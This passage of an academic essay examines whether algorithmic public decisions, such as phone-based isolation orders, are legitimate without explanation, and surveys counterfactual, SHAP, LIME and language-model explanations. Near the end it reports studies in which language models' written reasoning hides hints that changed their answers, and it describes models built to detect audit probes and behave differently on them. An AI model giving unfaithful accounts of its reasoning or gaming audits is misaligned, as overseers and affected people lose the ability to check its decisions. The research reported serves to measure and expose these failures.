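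It is hard to find a case that settles this disagreement. Suppose two ministries issue identical, correct orders and hear appeals fairly, but only one could explain its system to the public if asked. Whether the opaque ministry has done wrong depends on whether people have a right to be able to check on those who govern them. So the disagreement is largely about whether this right exists, which Lazar's second premise was meant to establish. In practice the same systems usually fail on both views, because people who can't see how a decision was made often can't appeal against it either.

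Volkov also argues that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to these obligations in the relevant way, so the standards for human government apply to them with less force. This may be true of an imaginary state run by an algorithm. It doesn't weaken the standards for a health ministry, because the ministry chose the software, sends the orders and has all the obligations it had before.

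Stone and Mittelstadt have a different doubt about borrowing theories that philosophers designed for states. Consent rarely works for automated systems, because people don't understand them and often can't refuse, as the woman couldn't. Another theory, from Rawls, requires power to be justifiable by public reasons, meaning reasons that no reasonable person would reject. Reuben Binns has applied this idea to algorithms. But Rawls meant it for constitutional essentials, such as equal political rights, on which reasonable people can agree. To prevent one crime, a court might have to jail people who would never have reoffended, and reasonable people won't agree on how many it should jail. The designer of an isolation system has to make a similar choice between confining healthy people and missing infected ones, and public reasons may not settle it.

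This is only a minor problem for Lazar. He suggests that officials' reasons should perhaps be public in Rawls's sense, but he thinks it matters more that the reasons are on the record so that people can object to them. He bases authority on democratic authorisation. Voting can settle a question on which reasonable people disagree, and Stone and Mittelstadt also consider democratic authorisation the most promising of the three approaches in the published version of their paper.

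Their work even strengthens his demand for an audit trail. They argue that automation can create a new relation of power, either because an outside company makes some of the choices or because officials can do things they couldn't do before. If so, a ministry can't assume that its authority to send out human contact tracers also covers software that tracks everyone's phone.

### Legitimacy that people cannot detect

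A more fundamental objection is that a government might be legitimate or illegitimate without ordinary people being able to know it. Brinkmann (2023) defends this view in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, although he starts with a case that seems to count against it. Anthony's country conscripts him to fight in a war that is just, but only for reasons that its top politicians and diplomats keep secret. Anthony looks carefully for a justification and finds none, and it seems wrong to make him fight.

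Brinkmann argues that extreme injustice makes power illegitimate, and that people sometimes can't detect it. He describes a talented working-class student of colour at a prejudiced elite college. His tutors treat him more harshly than other students, his classmates denigrate him, his work suffers and he drops out. Everyone, perhaps including the student, concludes that he wasn't good enough. The dean takes this treatment for "tough love" and banter. Whole societies have made this kind of mistake, and some people in societies based on slavery or colonial exploitation were in no position to know that these were wrong.

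He adds that people use the idea of legitimacy to criticise those in power. If a government were illegitimate only when its subjects could tell that it was, one that taught its subjects to accept their oppression could not be criticised as illegitimate.

Lazar could accept all of these examples. They show that a government can be illegitimate without anyone noticing, and he denies only that one can be legitimate without anyone being able to tell. But if a deeply unjust society can look fine to ordinary people who live in it, then people in a just society may be unable to rule out that they live in an unjust one. They wouldn't know that their government was legitimate, so it would fail Lazar's standard for legitimacy, and hardly any government would meet it.

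Lazar can avoid part of this problem because his requirement covers procedures and authority, not justice in general. It is usually easier to find out whether parliament approved a tracking programme than whether society as a whole is just. However, treating like cases alike is one of his procedural standards, and the college violates it in a way that the dean can't see. Lazar asks only what a reasonably competent citizen could determine, but that doesn't remove the difficulty, because the dean is presumably competent. Brinkmann raises a similar difficulty for theories that consider only reasonable people. If "reasonable" means having the right moral views, the theory is circular, and if it has its ordinary meaning, the people at the college count as reasonable.

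It seems better to weaken the requirement. The dean fails to see the injustice because of his own prejudices, which no government can remove by publishing documents. The woman fails to understand her order because the ministry withholds the evidence or bought a system that can't supply it. A government can reasonably have a duty not to create obstacles like hers, even if many like the dean's remain. Brinkmann's examples don't refute this weaker requirement. But it makes publicity one of the duties of those in power, and no longer part of what legitimacy is.

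Brinkmann also thinks that people can be under an authority without being able to know it. He imagines a radical feminist government that has the right to make laws against patriarchy, even for sexists who deny its right to exist and can't see that they are wrong. This supports the view that the litter constables have authority and you have an excuse. But the cases aren't quite alike, because other people can presumably verify how the feminist government came to power, while nobody can verify the constables.

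### When officials need secrecy

Some systems work only if people don't know how they work. Businesses that understood a search engine's ranking rules would game them, and an army can't explain its targeting to the enemy. Lazar accepts that such considerations may occasionally override the publicity requirement, but he thinks they rarely need to, because officials can explain the system in a secure setting to elected representatives whom the public trusts with this task. An army's need for secrecy doesn't weaken its duty to give this explanation, which it owes to the civilians in whose name it fights.

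This arrangement is sensible and resembles the committee that oversees a blinded trial. Under it, however, citizens check that someone trustworthy is monitoring the army, rather than checking for themselves that the army follows its rules. The third premise is then true only in a modified form, in which someone must receive an explanation but most people need only good evidence that this person is competent and independent. The representatives must also get the truth, which even the cabinet did not get in the Robodebt case.

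A secret briefing doesn't help the person who has to stay at home either. If the ministry shows a parliamentary committee its matching rule and error rates, the committee may rightly conclude that the programme as a whole is legitimate, but the woman still can't say whether her phone was at the bus station. The risk of gaming is a poor reason for refusing to tell her, since people who learn to avoid isolation orders by staying away from infected people are doing what the ministry wants. The patient's privacy is a better reason, but it may be possible to protect it while telling her at least the hour.

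### Illegitimate or less legitimate

Lazar's argument depends mainly on the second premise. Taken literally, this premise makes publicity a condition of legitimacy, so power nobody can check isn't legitimate at all. He seems to endorse this in his conclusion, where he writes that if the public can't determine whether its government is legitimate, "then you already have your answer". But in the next paragraph he says that legitimacy and authority come in degrees.

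The cases support the strict conclusion only when almost everything is hidden. Citizens of the secret state can't hold anyone to account, and the litter constables can't show anyone that the town appointed them. A health ministry with a published statute, a known matching rule, a record of who approved the system and a working appeal is less legitimate than it could be if nobody can explain some of its matches, but it is not illegitimate. If it also hid the rule, or couldn't say who had approved the system, each failure would make the others worse, because people would have less information to make up for what was missing.

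Brinkmann discusses the idea that legitimacy should be knowable to as many people as possible, and points out a problem with treating this as a matter of degree. A strict requirement works like the rule "don't kill". Once some opacity is acceptable, it becomes more like "kill as few people as necessary", a goal that officials can weigh against other goals, and an argument for the strict rule doesn't automatically support the goal. Brinkmann adds that putting transparency first would favour very simple theories of legitimacy over better ones. It would also favour simple decision systems over better ones. Anyone can check a rule about two metres and 15 minutes, but a learned model might find the same number of infections while confining half as many healthy people. The publicity requirement is a reason for the ministry to prefer the simple rule, but it doesn't determine how many extra people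 the ministry may confine in order to use a rule that citizens can check.

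## The argument that people need explanations to defend their interests

Lazar thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, so his argument gives the woman with the isolation order little claim to one herself. In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people in the woman's position have a right to an explanation because they need one to look after their own interests.

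Vredenburgh compares such people to Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, who is prosecuted and dies without learning what he is accused of. Her main real-world example is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The city used its scores to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the fired teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs.

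### From an interest to a right

Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what powerful people may do at their own discretion. Such limits are burdensome, so not every interest justifies one. The interest must be important, widely shared and under threat, and the limit must protect it better than the alternatives. The burden must also be tolerable, which for Vredenburgh means that nobody affected could reasonably reject it. For example, a woman may be curious about how a patient caught a disease, but satisfying her curiosity isn't worth burdening a ministry.

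The interest that Vredenburgh has in mind is informed self-advocacy, which she divides into three abilities. Representation is the ability to tell decision-makers what matters to you while they are making the rules. Agency is the ability to plan your conduct around the rules they have made, and accountability is the ability to get mistakes and unfair treatment put right. Agency partly depends on accountability, because there is little point in planning around a rule if officials misapply it and you can't correct them. The woman could use all three:

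| Ability | When she uses it | What she needs to know | What she could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Before the ministry adopts its rule | The proposed rule and the reasons for it | Object that contact through a wall shouldn't count |
| Agency | Before she gets an order | The rule and how the disease spreads | Open a window on the bus, or get off after ten minutes |
| Accountability | After she gets an order | The rule and why it applies to her | Point out that her sister had her phone that day |

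Vredenburgh thinks these abilities matter most in hierarchies that people can't leave. People at the top of a hierarchy make rules, back them with sanctions and decide how to apply them, so they can abuse their position. They can also make honest mistakes, because nobody in a large organisation knows everything relevant. But hierarchies are useful, and Vredenburgh doesn't demand burdensome explanations from all of them. If a chess club turns the woman away without explanation, she can join another. But she can't escape the health ministry's power, and few people can do without the jobs or credit that some private institutions control.

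Vredenburgh uses the example of punishment to show that legitimacy depends on informed self-advocacy. Most people accept that a state may punish someone only if he had an opportunity to obey the rule. The comparison fits isolation orders imperfectly, because quarantine isn't a punishment and even someone who knows the rule can't keep away from patients she doesn't know are infected. The woman's strongest claim is therefore about what she can do after the order, when she needs to find out whether the ministry made a mistake.

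### The content of the explanation

Vredenburgh thinks people need a normative explanation for representation and accountability, which gives the rule and the main reasons for adopting it or for applying it to them. For agency, they need a causal explanation, which gives the rule and the things that generally produce the outcome it selects for. A borrower, for example, should learn what makes people likely to repay their loans, but doesn't need to learn how the bank's model calculated her score. Vredenburgh also doesn't think people usually need to know what motivated an official.

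This kind of causal explanation also makes gaming less harmful. If the woman learns only that the ministry compares the positions of phones, she might leave hers at home. If she learns that long contact in closed rooms spreads the disease, she has a reason to avoid closed rooms.

Vredenburgh argues that people need reasons as well as rules, using the example of the US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 consultation on repealing its net neutrality rules. If the commission had asked only whether internet providers should have to treat all data equally, many people wouldn't have understood the question or known what to consider. Similarly, asking citizens whether 15 minutes is the right threshold for isolation is pointless unless they know roughly how many infections it would catch and how many healthy people it would confine.

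One might object that to defend their interests, people need only evidence that something is wrong, not an explanation. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled service jobs that involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. Nobody explained the rejections to him, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father. An applicant who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score may not know that employers use it as a sign of trustworthiness, let alone that it is probably a poor one. This reply shows that non-experts need help, but the help could come from a lawyer or from an explanation, and Vredenburgh asks for both.

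### Whether the cost is tolerable

An explanation detailed enough to be accurate may be too complicated for most people to use, while a simple one may leave out what matters. Officials could tailor an explanation to each person, but they would have to collect a lot of data about her and document every detail of the decision. Vredenburgh proposes that officials give a high-level description of their rules and that experts help people use it for free. Officials could still use a complex model as long as simpler rules describe its behaviour well enough.

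She argues that this is feasible because the law already makes similar demands. British guidance on workplace discipline, for instance, calls for clear rules and a record of the reasons for any action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act also provides a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role certain high-risk systems play in a decision.

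The free experts would partly replace people whom automation has removed. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received refusal notices citing "failure to cooperate". Previously, they could call a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing. A state senator complained that they no longer had anyone to call. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns. If 40 people in the same block of flats asked her about their isolation orders, she might suspect that the system was matching phones through the walls.

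Such a pattern can trigger the duty to explain. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a hiring procedure is suspect if it selects members of a protected group at 80 per cent or less of the rate for the most successful group. If an employer hires half of the white applicants but only 35 per cent of the black applicants, the ratio is 70 per cent, and the employer has to justify the procedure. Justifying the procedure takes less work than explaining every rejection, but it doesn't help the victim of an isolated mistake.

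Vredenburgh uses Australia's Robodebt scheme to show that a general explanation can be enough. Once campaigners had publicised the averaging method, people could dispute their debts without a detailed account of their own cases. But these people already knew, or could look up, what they had earned. The woman doesn't know where the patient was, so even if she knows the 15-minute rule, she can't tell whether the ministry applied it correctly without some facts about the supposed contact. Vredenburgh can accept this, since a normative explanation should show why the rule applies, but including these facts makes the explanation harder to provide and puts the patient's privacy at risk.

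Simplified rules also cause trouble if the ministry uses them to explain an inscrutable model. Suppose the rules fit 95 per cent of its orders. In a weekend with 30,000 orders, as in Israel in 2020, 1,500 people would get an explanation that didn't fit their case, and some of them would probably appeal on the wrong grounds.

Vredenburgh's answer depends on what is at stake. If little is at stake, people have no right to an explanation. If an institution distributes important benefits, a fairly abstract explanation may be enough, as long as everyone competing for them is equally well informed. But if it imposes serious harms or decides on entitlements, it may not use an opaque procedure that gives people no chance to understand how to follow its rules. Two weeks of confinement is a serious harm, so the ministry might have to give up its model even if the model confined fewer healthy people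 than a simple rule would. The additional healthy people confined under the simple rule would have a complaint too. Vredenburgh's own test requires that nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement, and it isn't obvious that the woman's complaint is stronger than theirs.

Edwards and Veale (2018) object in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that a right to explanation leaves individuals to challenge bad decisions themselves. Few people have used their legal right to see the data organisations hold about them, and Edwards and Veale expect even fewer to ask for explanations. They add that the remedy will often come too late. If the ministry took ten days to answer the woman, she would have only four days of isolation left to appeal against.

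Vredenburgh agrees that people can't use an explanation to overturn a decision unless they can appeal. She also thinks it is sometimes better to reduce people's need to defend themselves than to help them do it. For example, the ministry could compensate people for lost wages, so that a mistaken order would do less damage.

### Autonomy

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, thinks that people could still have a complaint even if the ministry's system is accurate and appeals are quick and fair. Vaassen imagines a program, GOV-1, that selects candidates for all government jobs better than any team of people could. Applicants can ask for a different, non-AI system to reconsider, the government takes responsibility for mistakes, and everyone trusts GOV-1. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers to its questionnaire. A student who wants a government job can't tell whether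 to work for higher grades or spend a year abroad, so she can't sensibly decide how much of the rest of her life to give up for the job.

Vaassen defines a system as opaque to someone to the extent that she isn't in a position to grasp what causes its results. Roughly, something causes a result if changing it alone would change the result or its probability. So people who don't know the causes of a result don't know how to influence it. By definition, the people affected by an opaque system lack this knowledge, even if the system is reliable and fair. Vaassen adds that people who don't know how to influence an outcome are less responsible for it.

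This argument gives a reason to explain decisions even when they are correct and appeals work, and it helps determine how much to explain. Vaassen wants people to know about patterns that hold in a wide range of circumstances, such as nearly every job requiring a degree. They don't need to know that having a Twitter handle without numerals slightly helps lawyers with foreign degrees.

The argument is weaker for isolation orders, because people don't spend years preparing for them. Being confined for two weeks also limits the woman's autonomy far more than not knowing why. But a taxi driver who is repeatedly ordered to isolate has much the same problem as the student. He needs to know whether a screen behind his seat would help, or whether he should look for other work.

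Some philosophers think people have a claim to understand what happens to them even when they can't do anything about it. In 2015 an accident left Mikhail Arroyo unable to speak, walk or care for himself. His mother, Carmen, wanted him to move in with her, so her building's manager screened him with a program called CrimSAFE. It reported a disqualifying criminal record, although no court had convicted him. The report didn't include the date or nature of the supposed offence, so even the manager didn't know what it was.

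Carmen Arroyo lacked the information she needed to contest the refusal, which these philosophers regard as a restriction of her practical agency. They argue that the refusal also restricted her cognitive agency, her ability to decide for herself what to make of events in her life. She couldn't tell whether her son had been the victim of a mistake, a prejudice or a harsh rule. Cognitive agency may require less technical detail than an appeal. It might be enough for her to know that a program had made the assessment, which factors it used and what its main flaws were.

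This partly answers the objection that explanations come too late. On the fifteenth day the woman can no longer appeal against her isolation, but she might still want to know whether she had put her parents in danger. But people have an interest in understanding almost everything important that happens to them, so the philosophers who make this argument allow other considerations to outweigh the claim to an explanation. The patient's privacy might well do so.

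In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, Sarid and Ben-Zvi apply a similar idea to government agencies, much as Mashaw does. Like Danaher, they worry that inscrutable systems will gradually make public life harder to understand.

### The case against a right to explanation

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no right to most kinds of explanation in most cases. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They conclude that these rights are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what their defenders want.

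A right to an explanation of the woman's own order could run into these problems. If the order came from an inscrutable model, the ministry might have no true explanation to give her. If it came from the 15-minute rule, the ministry could explain it, but offering everyone a free test after a few days might release more healthy people than explanations would, and they wouldn't have to argue with anyone.

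A right based on public reason would entitle her to a justification that no reasonable person would reject. If the ministry has such a justification, arguably the programme is already justified, and her right to hear it adds little. If the ministry doesn't have one, its main failure is that it lacks a justification, not that it hasn't explained itself. Lazar would reply that the public needs to be able to find out whether the ministry has one.

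A higher-level explanation of the whole system would give the woman its rules and error rates, but an independent auditor could make better use of these than she could. This objection also challenges Vredenburgh, whose rules are high-level too and who admits that people need experts to use them. Still, an expert provided free of charge would work for the woman, as a lawyer works for a client. An auditor might reasonably approve a system that wrongly confines one person in 20, which would not help her if she were wrongly confined.

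Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for those in similar areas of social and natural science policy. For example, few people think a central bank owes each borrower an explanation of the economic model behind its interest rates. Vredenburgh avoids some of this criticism because she applies the right to human bureaucracies too. An isolation order also differs from an interest rate because it rests on a factual claim about a particular person, who may know that the claim is false.

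Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision about an individual. But they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. The case of the Israeli contractor and his former partner gives them some support, because it was her appeals that raised suspicion. Still, an explanation for the first order might have spared her the later orders.

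The rarity of these cases may also matter less than Karlan and Kugelberg suggest. Nobody can tell in advance which mistaken orders only an explanation would expose, so the ministry can't limit its explanations to those. Courts likewise let detainees challenge their detention even if most detentions are lawful. How much the ministry must do or give up to explain its orders matters more. A small number of mistakes could justify adding the hour of the contact to a text message, but might not justify abandoning a much more accurate model.

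### Explanations that people can check

Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) argue that people's interest in self-advocacy can't by itself support a general right to explanation. To serve this interest, an explanation has to be reliable, so that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, so that someone can check it independently. If the ministry tells the woman that she was near a patient on Tuesday, but the model's output depended on something else, she will waste her appeal contesting that claim. If it tells her only that she had "close contact", she has nothing to check.

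An organisation can also mislead people by telling them only part of the truth. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that choosing what to disclose gives a decision-maker a great deal of power over the person affected. The ministry might, for instance, mention only the evidence that is hardest to dispute.

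Cordasco and Véliz argue that reliability and verifiability conflict with accuracy when a decision is open-ended, meaning that the decision-maker has to discover the criteria instead of fixing them in advance. Suppose a council is hiring a director for a failing children's home. The panel starts with a list of qualifications. During the interviews, it meets a candidate who immediately notices which staff are afraid of each other, and it realises that the home needs this quality. The panel would struggle to describe it in terms an outsider could check. If the panel had to give checkable reasons, it might hire someone with more years of experience and make a worse choice. Or it could hire the perceptive candidate and cite her experience, but its explanation would be false.

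Cordasco and Véliz think a similar trade-off applies to AI systems. They conclude that requiring "thick" explanations would systematically make decisions worse. They accept that organisations sometimes owe people such explanations anyway, for the sake of legality, fairness or trust.

Isolation orders don't seem to be open-ended in this sense. The ministry knows in advance that it is looking for people who are likely to infect others, and later tests can show how often it was right. A learned model might reveal new signs of infection, but the ministry already knows that infection is what matters. Early in an epidemic, officials may lack evidence about whether brief contact outdoors is dangerous, but they still have a criterion for deciding whom to isolate. They do have to choose how many healthy people to confine, which no model could determine for them. An inscrutable model might still be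 more accurate than any rule that people can check, but that has to be tested case by case.

Many benefit decisions, including those in Robodebt, are even less open-ended, because legislation sets the income limits. Cordasco and Véliz's argument is stronger for some other welfare decisions. If a statute offers help in cases of "exceptional hardship" without defining it, for example, officials have to work out case by case what qualifies.

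Even then, the other grounds that Cordasco and Véliz mention usually still apply to public bodies. An official who confines someone or stops her benefits needs a legal power to do it, and the person needs to know enough to tell whether the official had that power. Trust is a less useful ground in the woman's case. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base a right to explanation on trust between businesses and the people whose data they use, and reject the idea that informed consent is a single, completed transaction. But the woman never consented to the tracking.

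### From a wronged person to an illegitimate authority

If Vredenburgh is right, the ministry wrongs the woman by leaving her order unexplained. But the ministry could still be legitimate, because legitimate authorities often wrong people. If the police lose a suspect's belongings, they owe him an apology and compensation, but they keep their authority to make arrests. The autonomy-based arguments have the same problem, since governments limit people's autonomy in many ways without becoming illegitimate. Conversely, Lazar holds that power can be illegitimate even when the person subject to it has no complaint of her own.

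Connecting the two conclusions requires the premise that an authority exercises power legitimately only if the people subject to it can follow its rules and correct its mistakes. Vredenburgh accepts this premise for hierarchies that people can't leave. On this premise, explanation is one of the procedures that bind the ministry, so the ministry exceeds the limits on its power when it doesn't explain its orders.

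The part about correcting mistakes is plausible. A law that lets the ministry confine only people who have been near a patient doesn't restrain it much if nobody can show that it confined someone who hadn't been. But an inspector with access to the phone records might be able to show this without any explanation being given to the woman, and a prompt test would at least get her released if she were healthy. The premise therefore supports a duty to explain only where such alternatives are missing or work badly.

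How often the ministry fails also matters. Being unable to answer one phone call may make one order illegitimate, but if the ministry can't answer anyone and has no other way to find its mistakes, the whole tracking programme is illegitimate by this premise.

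## What technical methods of explanation can tell a person

If a ministry owes people explanations but uses a model they can't understand, it can switch to one they can. If it keeps its current model, it can tell people what would have changed the result, calculate how much each fact contributed to it, or have a language model write out reasons. These techniques answer different questions, as a small invented example shows.

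Suppose a model estimates the risk that contact with a patient infected someone. It considers only how long the contact lasted and where it took place:

| | Outdoors | Indoors |
|---|---|---|
| Short contact | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Long contact | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The health ministry sends an alert to anyone whose risk is above 0.10, ordering them to isolate. A woman had a long indoor contact, which puts her risk at 0.20, so she gets an alert.

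### Models simple enough to read

The table is the whole model, so the model needs no separate explanation. The woman can see that only long indoor contacts lead to an alert, and a lawyer or journalist can check the rule for everyone else. The table also shows that the length of a contact matters much more indoors, where it adds 0.15 to the risk, than outdoors, where it adds 0.04.

Tables like this quickly become too big to read. A table for a model that uses 20 yes-or-no facts would need more than a million cells. Developers who want a readable model therefore have to restrict it, for example to a short list of rules or a score that people can add up by hand.

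A ministry can also keep a complicated model and explain its decisions afterwards. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who points out that such an explanation is usually a second model meant to copy most of what the first one does. If the copy were perfect, the ministry could use it and discard the original. So a simpler copy is normally wrong about some people, and Rudin advises against black-box models.

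Making a neural network small doesn't necessarily make it readable. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes tiny networks that researchers at the Alignment Research Center trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Despite substantial effort, they could not fully understand one with 432 parameters. Their standard of understanding is much stricter than the woman would need, but a ministry that wants a readable model should probably choose a different kind of model rather than a smaller network.

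### Counterfactual explanations

To find a counterfactual explanation, the ministry changes as little as possible about the woman's contact and runs the model again to see whether the alert disappears. Her risk would have been 0.05 if the contact had been short and 0.06 if it had been outdoors, and either change would have prevented the alert. The ministry can do this even with an inscrutable model, because it only needs to change the inputs and observe the outputs.

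This shows the woman which facts are worth disputing. If she was waiting on the platform and not inside the bus station, that one mistake is enough to overturn the order. She might also want to know which facts aren't worth disputing. A semi-factual explanation, as Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) call it in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, identifies a fact that could have been different without changing the result, such as the day of the week.

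A decision can have many counterfactuals. The ministry might mention only the length of the contact, and the woman wouldn't learn that going outside would also have helped. A model with hundreds of inputs could produce thousands of counterfactuals, including useless ones such as "if you had charged your phone before midnight". Critics also object that counterfactuals direct attention to what the person should change and away from the rules.

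Prajescu and Confalonieri add that people who ask why something happened usually have a particular alternative in mind. If the woman's friend sat next to her and got no alert, the woman may be asking why the ministry treated them differently. The answer may be that the friend's phone was switched off. Telling the woman that a shorter contact would have brought no alert would be accurate, but it wouldn't answer her question.

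A rule can be more informative than counterfactuals. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe a technique called LORE, which fits a simple rule to a model's outputs for cases similar to the person's and also finds rules for getting a different result. For the woman, the rule would be "if the contact was long and indoors, send an alert", which she would otherwise have to infer.

### Feature attributions

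Feature attributions divide a score among the facts that produced it. One popular method, SHAP, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it.

The method needs something to compare the woman's contact with. Suppose the ministry picks a short outdoor contact, which has a risk of 0.02. Her risk is 0.18 higher, and SHAP divides this difference between length and place. It does so by changing one fact at a time, in every possible order:

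- If length changes first, the risk rises by 0.04, from 0.02 to 0.06. Moving indoors then adds 0.14.
- If place changes first, the risk rises by 0.03, from 0.02 to 0.05. Lengthening the contact then adds 0.15.

The Shapley value of each fact is its average contribution across the possible orders. This is (0.04 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.095 for length and (0.14 + 0.03) / 2 = 0.085 for being indoors, which add up to the 0.18. Two facts have two possible orders, but 20 facts have more than two quintillion, so the software has to use shortcuts for larger models.

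Shapley values are easy to misread. A short indoor contact would have had a risk of 0.05, too low for an alert. But the woman might subtract the 0.095 attributed to the contact's length from 0.20 and conclude that the risk would have been 0.105, just enough for an alert. A contact that is both long and indoors is riskier than the separate effects would suggest. SHAP splits this extra risk equally between the two facts, but changing either fact removes all of it. She could therefore drop a good appeal because she misread a correct attribution.

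Another popular method, LIME, approximates the model with a simple formula that only has to work for cases similar to hers. It generates variations on her contact, runs the model on each, and fits the formula to the results, giving more weight to the variations most like the original. This example has only four possible contacts. If LIME weighted them all equally, its figures would be the same as SHAP's. If it gave no weight to the short outdoor contact, which is the least like hers, it would attribute 0.15 to length and 0.14 to being indoors.

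The second pair of figures correctly predicts that either change would prevent the alert. But the two add up to 0.29, more than the woman's whole risk, and the formula gives a short outdoor contact an impossible risk of minus 0.09. SHAP's figures also change if the ministry compares her contact with something else:

| Method | Length | Being indoors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, compared with a short outdoor contact | 0.095 | 0.085 |
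| SHAP, compared with a long outdoor contact | 0 | 0.14 |
| LIME, ignoring the short outdoor contact | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The arithmetic is correct in each method, but the methods give different results for the same decision by the same model because "how much did length matter?" has no single answer when the effect of length depends on place.

### What these explanations leave out

Neither the counterfactuals nor the attributions show whether the sensor's reading was correct. Both take the record of a long indoor contact as given. If the woman's phone had detected a patient's phone through the wall from the next flat, the ministry would get the same explanations. She can compare them with what she remembers, but only if she knows which contact the ministry means.

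These methods also don't show why the threshold is 0.10. If the model's estimates are right, 80 out of every 100 people with contacts like hers are healthy. A threshold of 0.25 would leave all 100 free, including the 20 who are infected. A threshold of 0.055 would also confine people with long outdoor contacts, 94 per cent of whom are healthy. Somebody decided that 0.10 was the right compromise, and the reasons may be recorded in the minutes of a meeting.

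The explanations also do not show who made this decision. It could have been the minister, an epidemiologist or a contractor's engineer. Lazar's audit trail would identify the person, which no calculation on the model's inputs can do.

Counterfactual explanations often leave out the organisation's choices, partly because developers usually vary the facts about the person and hold those choices fixed. But "If the ministry had set the threshold at 0.25, you would have had no alert" is also a true counterfactual, and it is easy to work out.

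### Whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually did. Anyone can check an explanation of the small model against its four numbers. A large model has no such short table of numbers, so people are tempted to judge an explanation by whether it sounds sensible.

An explanation of an algorithmic decision can be plausible without being correct. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses ran a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance, and found brain activity that seemed related to the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI research has the same problem. Feature attribution and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained neural networks,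 whose weights are still random. Such a network has not yet learned anything for an explanation to describe.

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat explanations as statistical estimates, state their uncertainty, and test them against alternatives. A ministry could at least run its explanation software on an untrained copy of its model. If the explanations looked much the same as those for the trained model, the ministry would know not to give people those explanations.

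The ministry may also prefer an unfaithful explanation. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues point out that people usually want an explanation so that they can get the decision changed, while the organisation giving it may want the decision to stand. They cite several techniques for manipulating explanations. The table above contains an easy one. A ministry that doesn't want to argue about how long contacts lasted can compare the woman's contact with a long outdoor one, and the explanation will then give length no weight. A more devious method exploits the invented cases that LIME relies on. A model that can recognise these cases can apply a respectable rule to them and a different rule to real people.

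### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write the woman a letter in plain English and answer her questions about it. This is far easier to understand than a table of Shapley values. But a fluent letter can still misdescribe how the decision was produced, even if the same model made the decision and wrote the letter.

Many language models now write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this working is faithful, researchers add a hint to a question and see whether it changes the answer. If it does, the working should mention the hint. In tests from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent.

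*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The test used 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. For example, a hint might claim that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The model's working acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of these cases, depending on the model.

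The kind of hint mattered too. When Young told the models that they had chosen the wrong answer in an earlier conversation, their working mentioned this only 35.5 per cent of the time. This is worrying for public bodies, because their files are full of earlier decisions. A model given a benefits file that contains a previous refusal might repeat the refusal and give other reasons for it.

The people affected would also normally see only the final answer, not the working. Using a rougher keyword method, Young found that the working mentioned the hint about 87.5 per cent of the time, but the final answer did so only about 28.6 per cent of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A public body that keeps only the final answer may therefore be discarding the best evidence of what influenced the decision.

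These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's version, nearly twice its earlier result, partly because Young's hints were more explicit. Two ways of judging the same responses gave overall rates of 69.7 and 82.6 per cent. Developers can train models to score higher on a particular measure of faithfulness, but according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the improvement may not carry over to other measures.

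Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more encouraging result by asking whether explanations help to predict what a model will do. They had a model answer a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. Other models then predicted its answer about a slightly different patient, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

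(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 per cent. The 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested scored between 11 and 37 per cent. The models' explanations of their own answers were also more useful than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answers. This suggests that language models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

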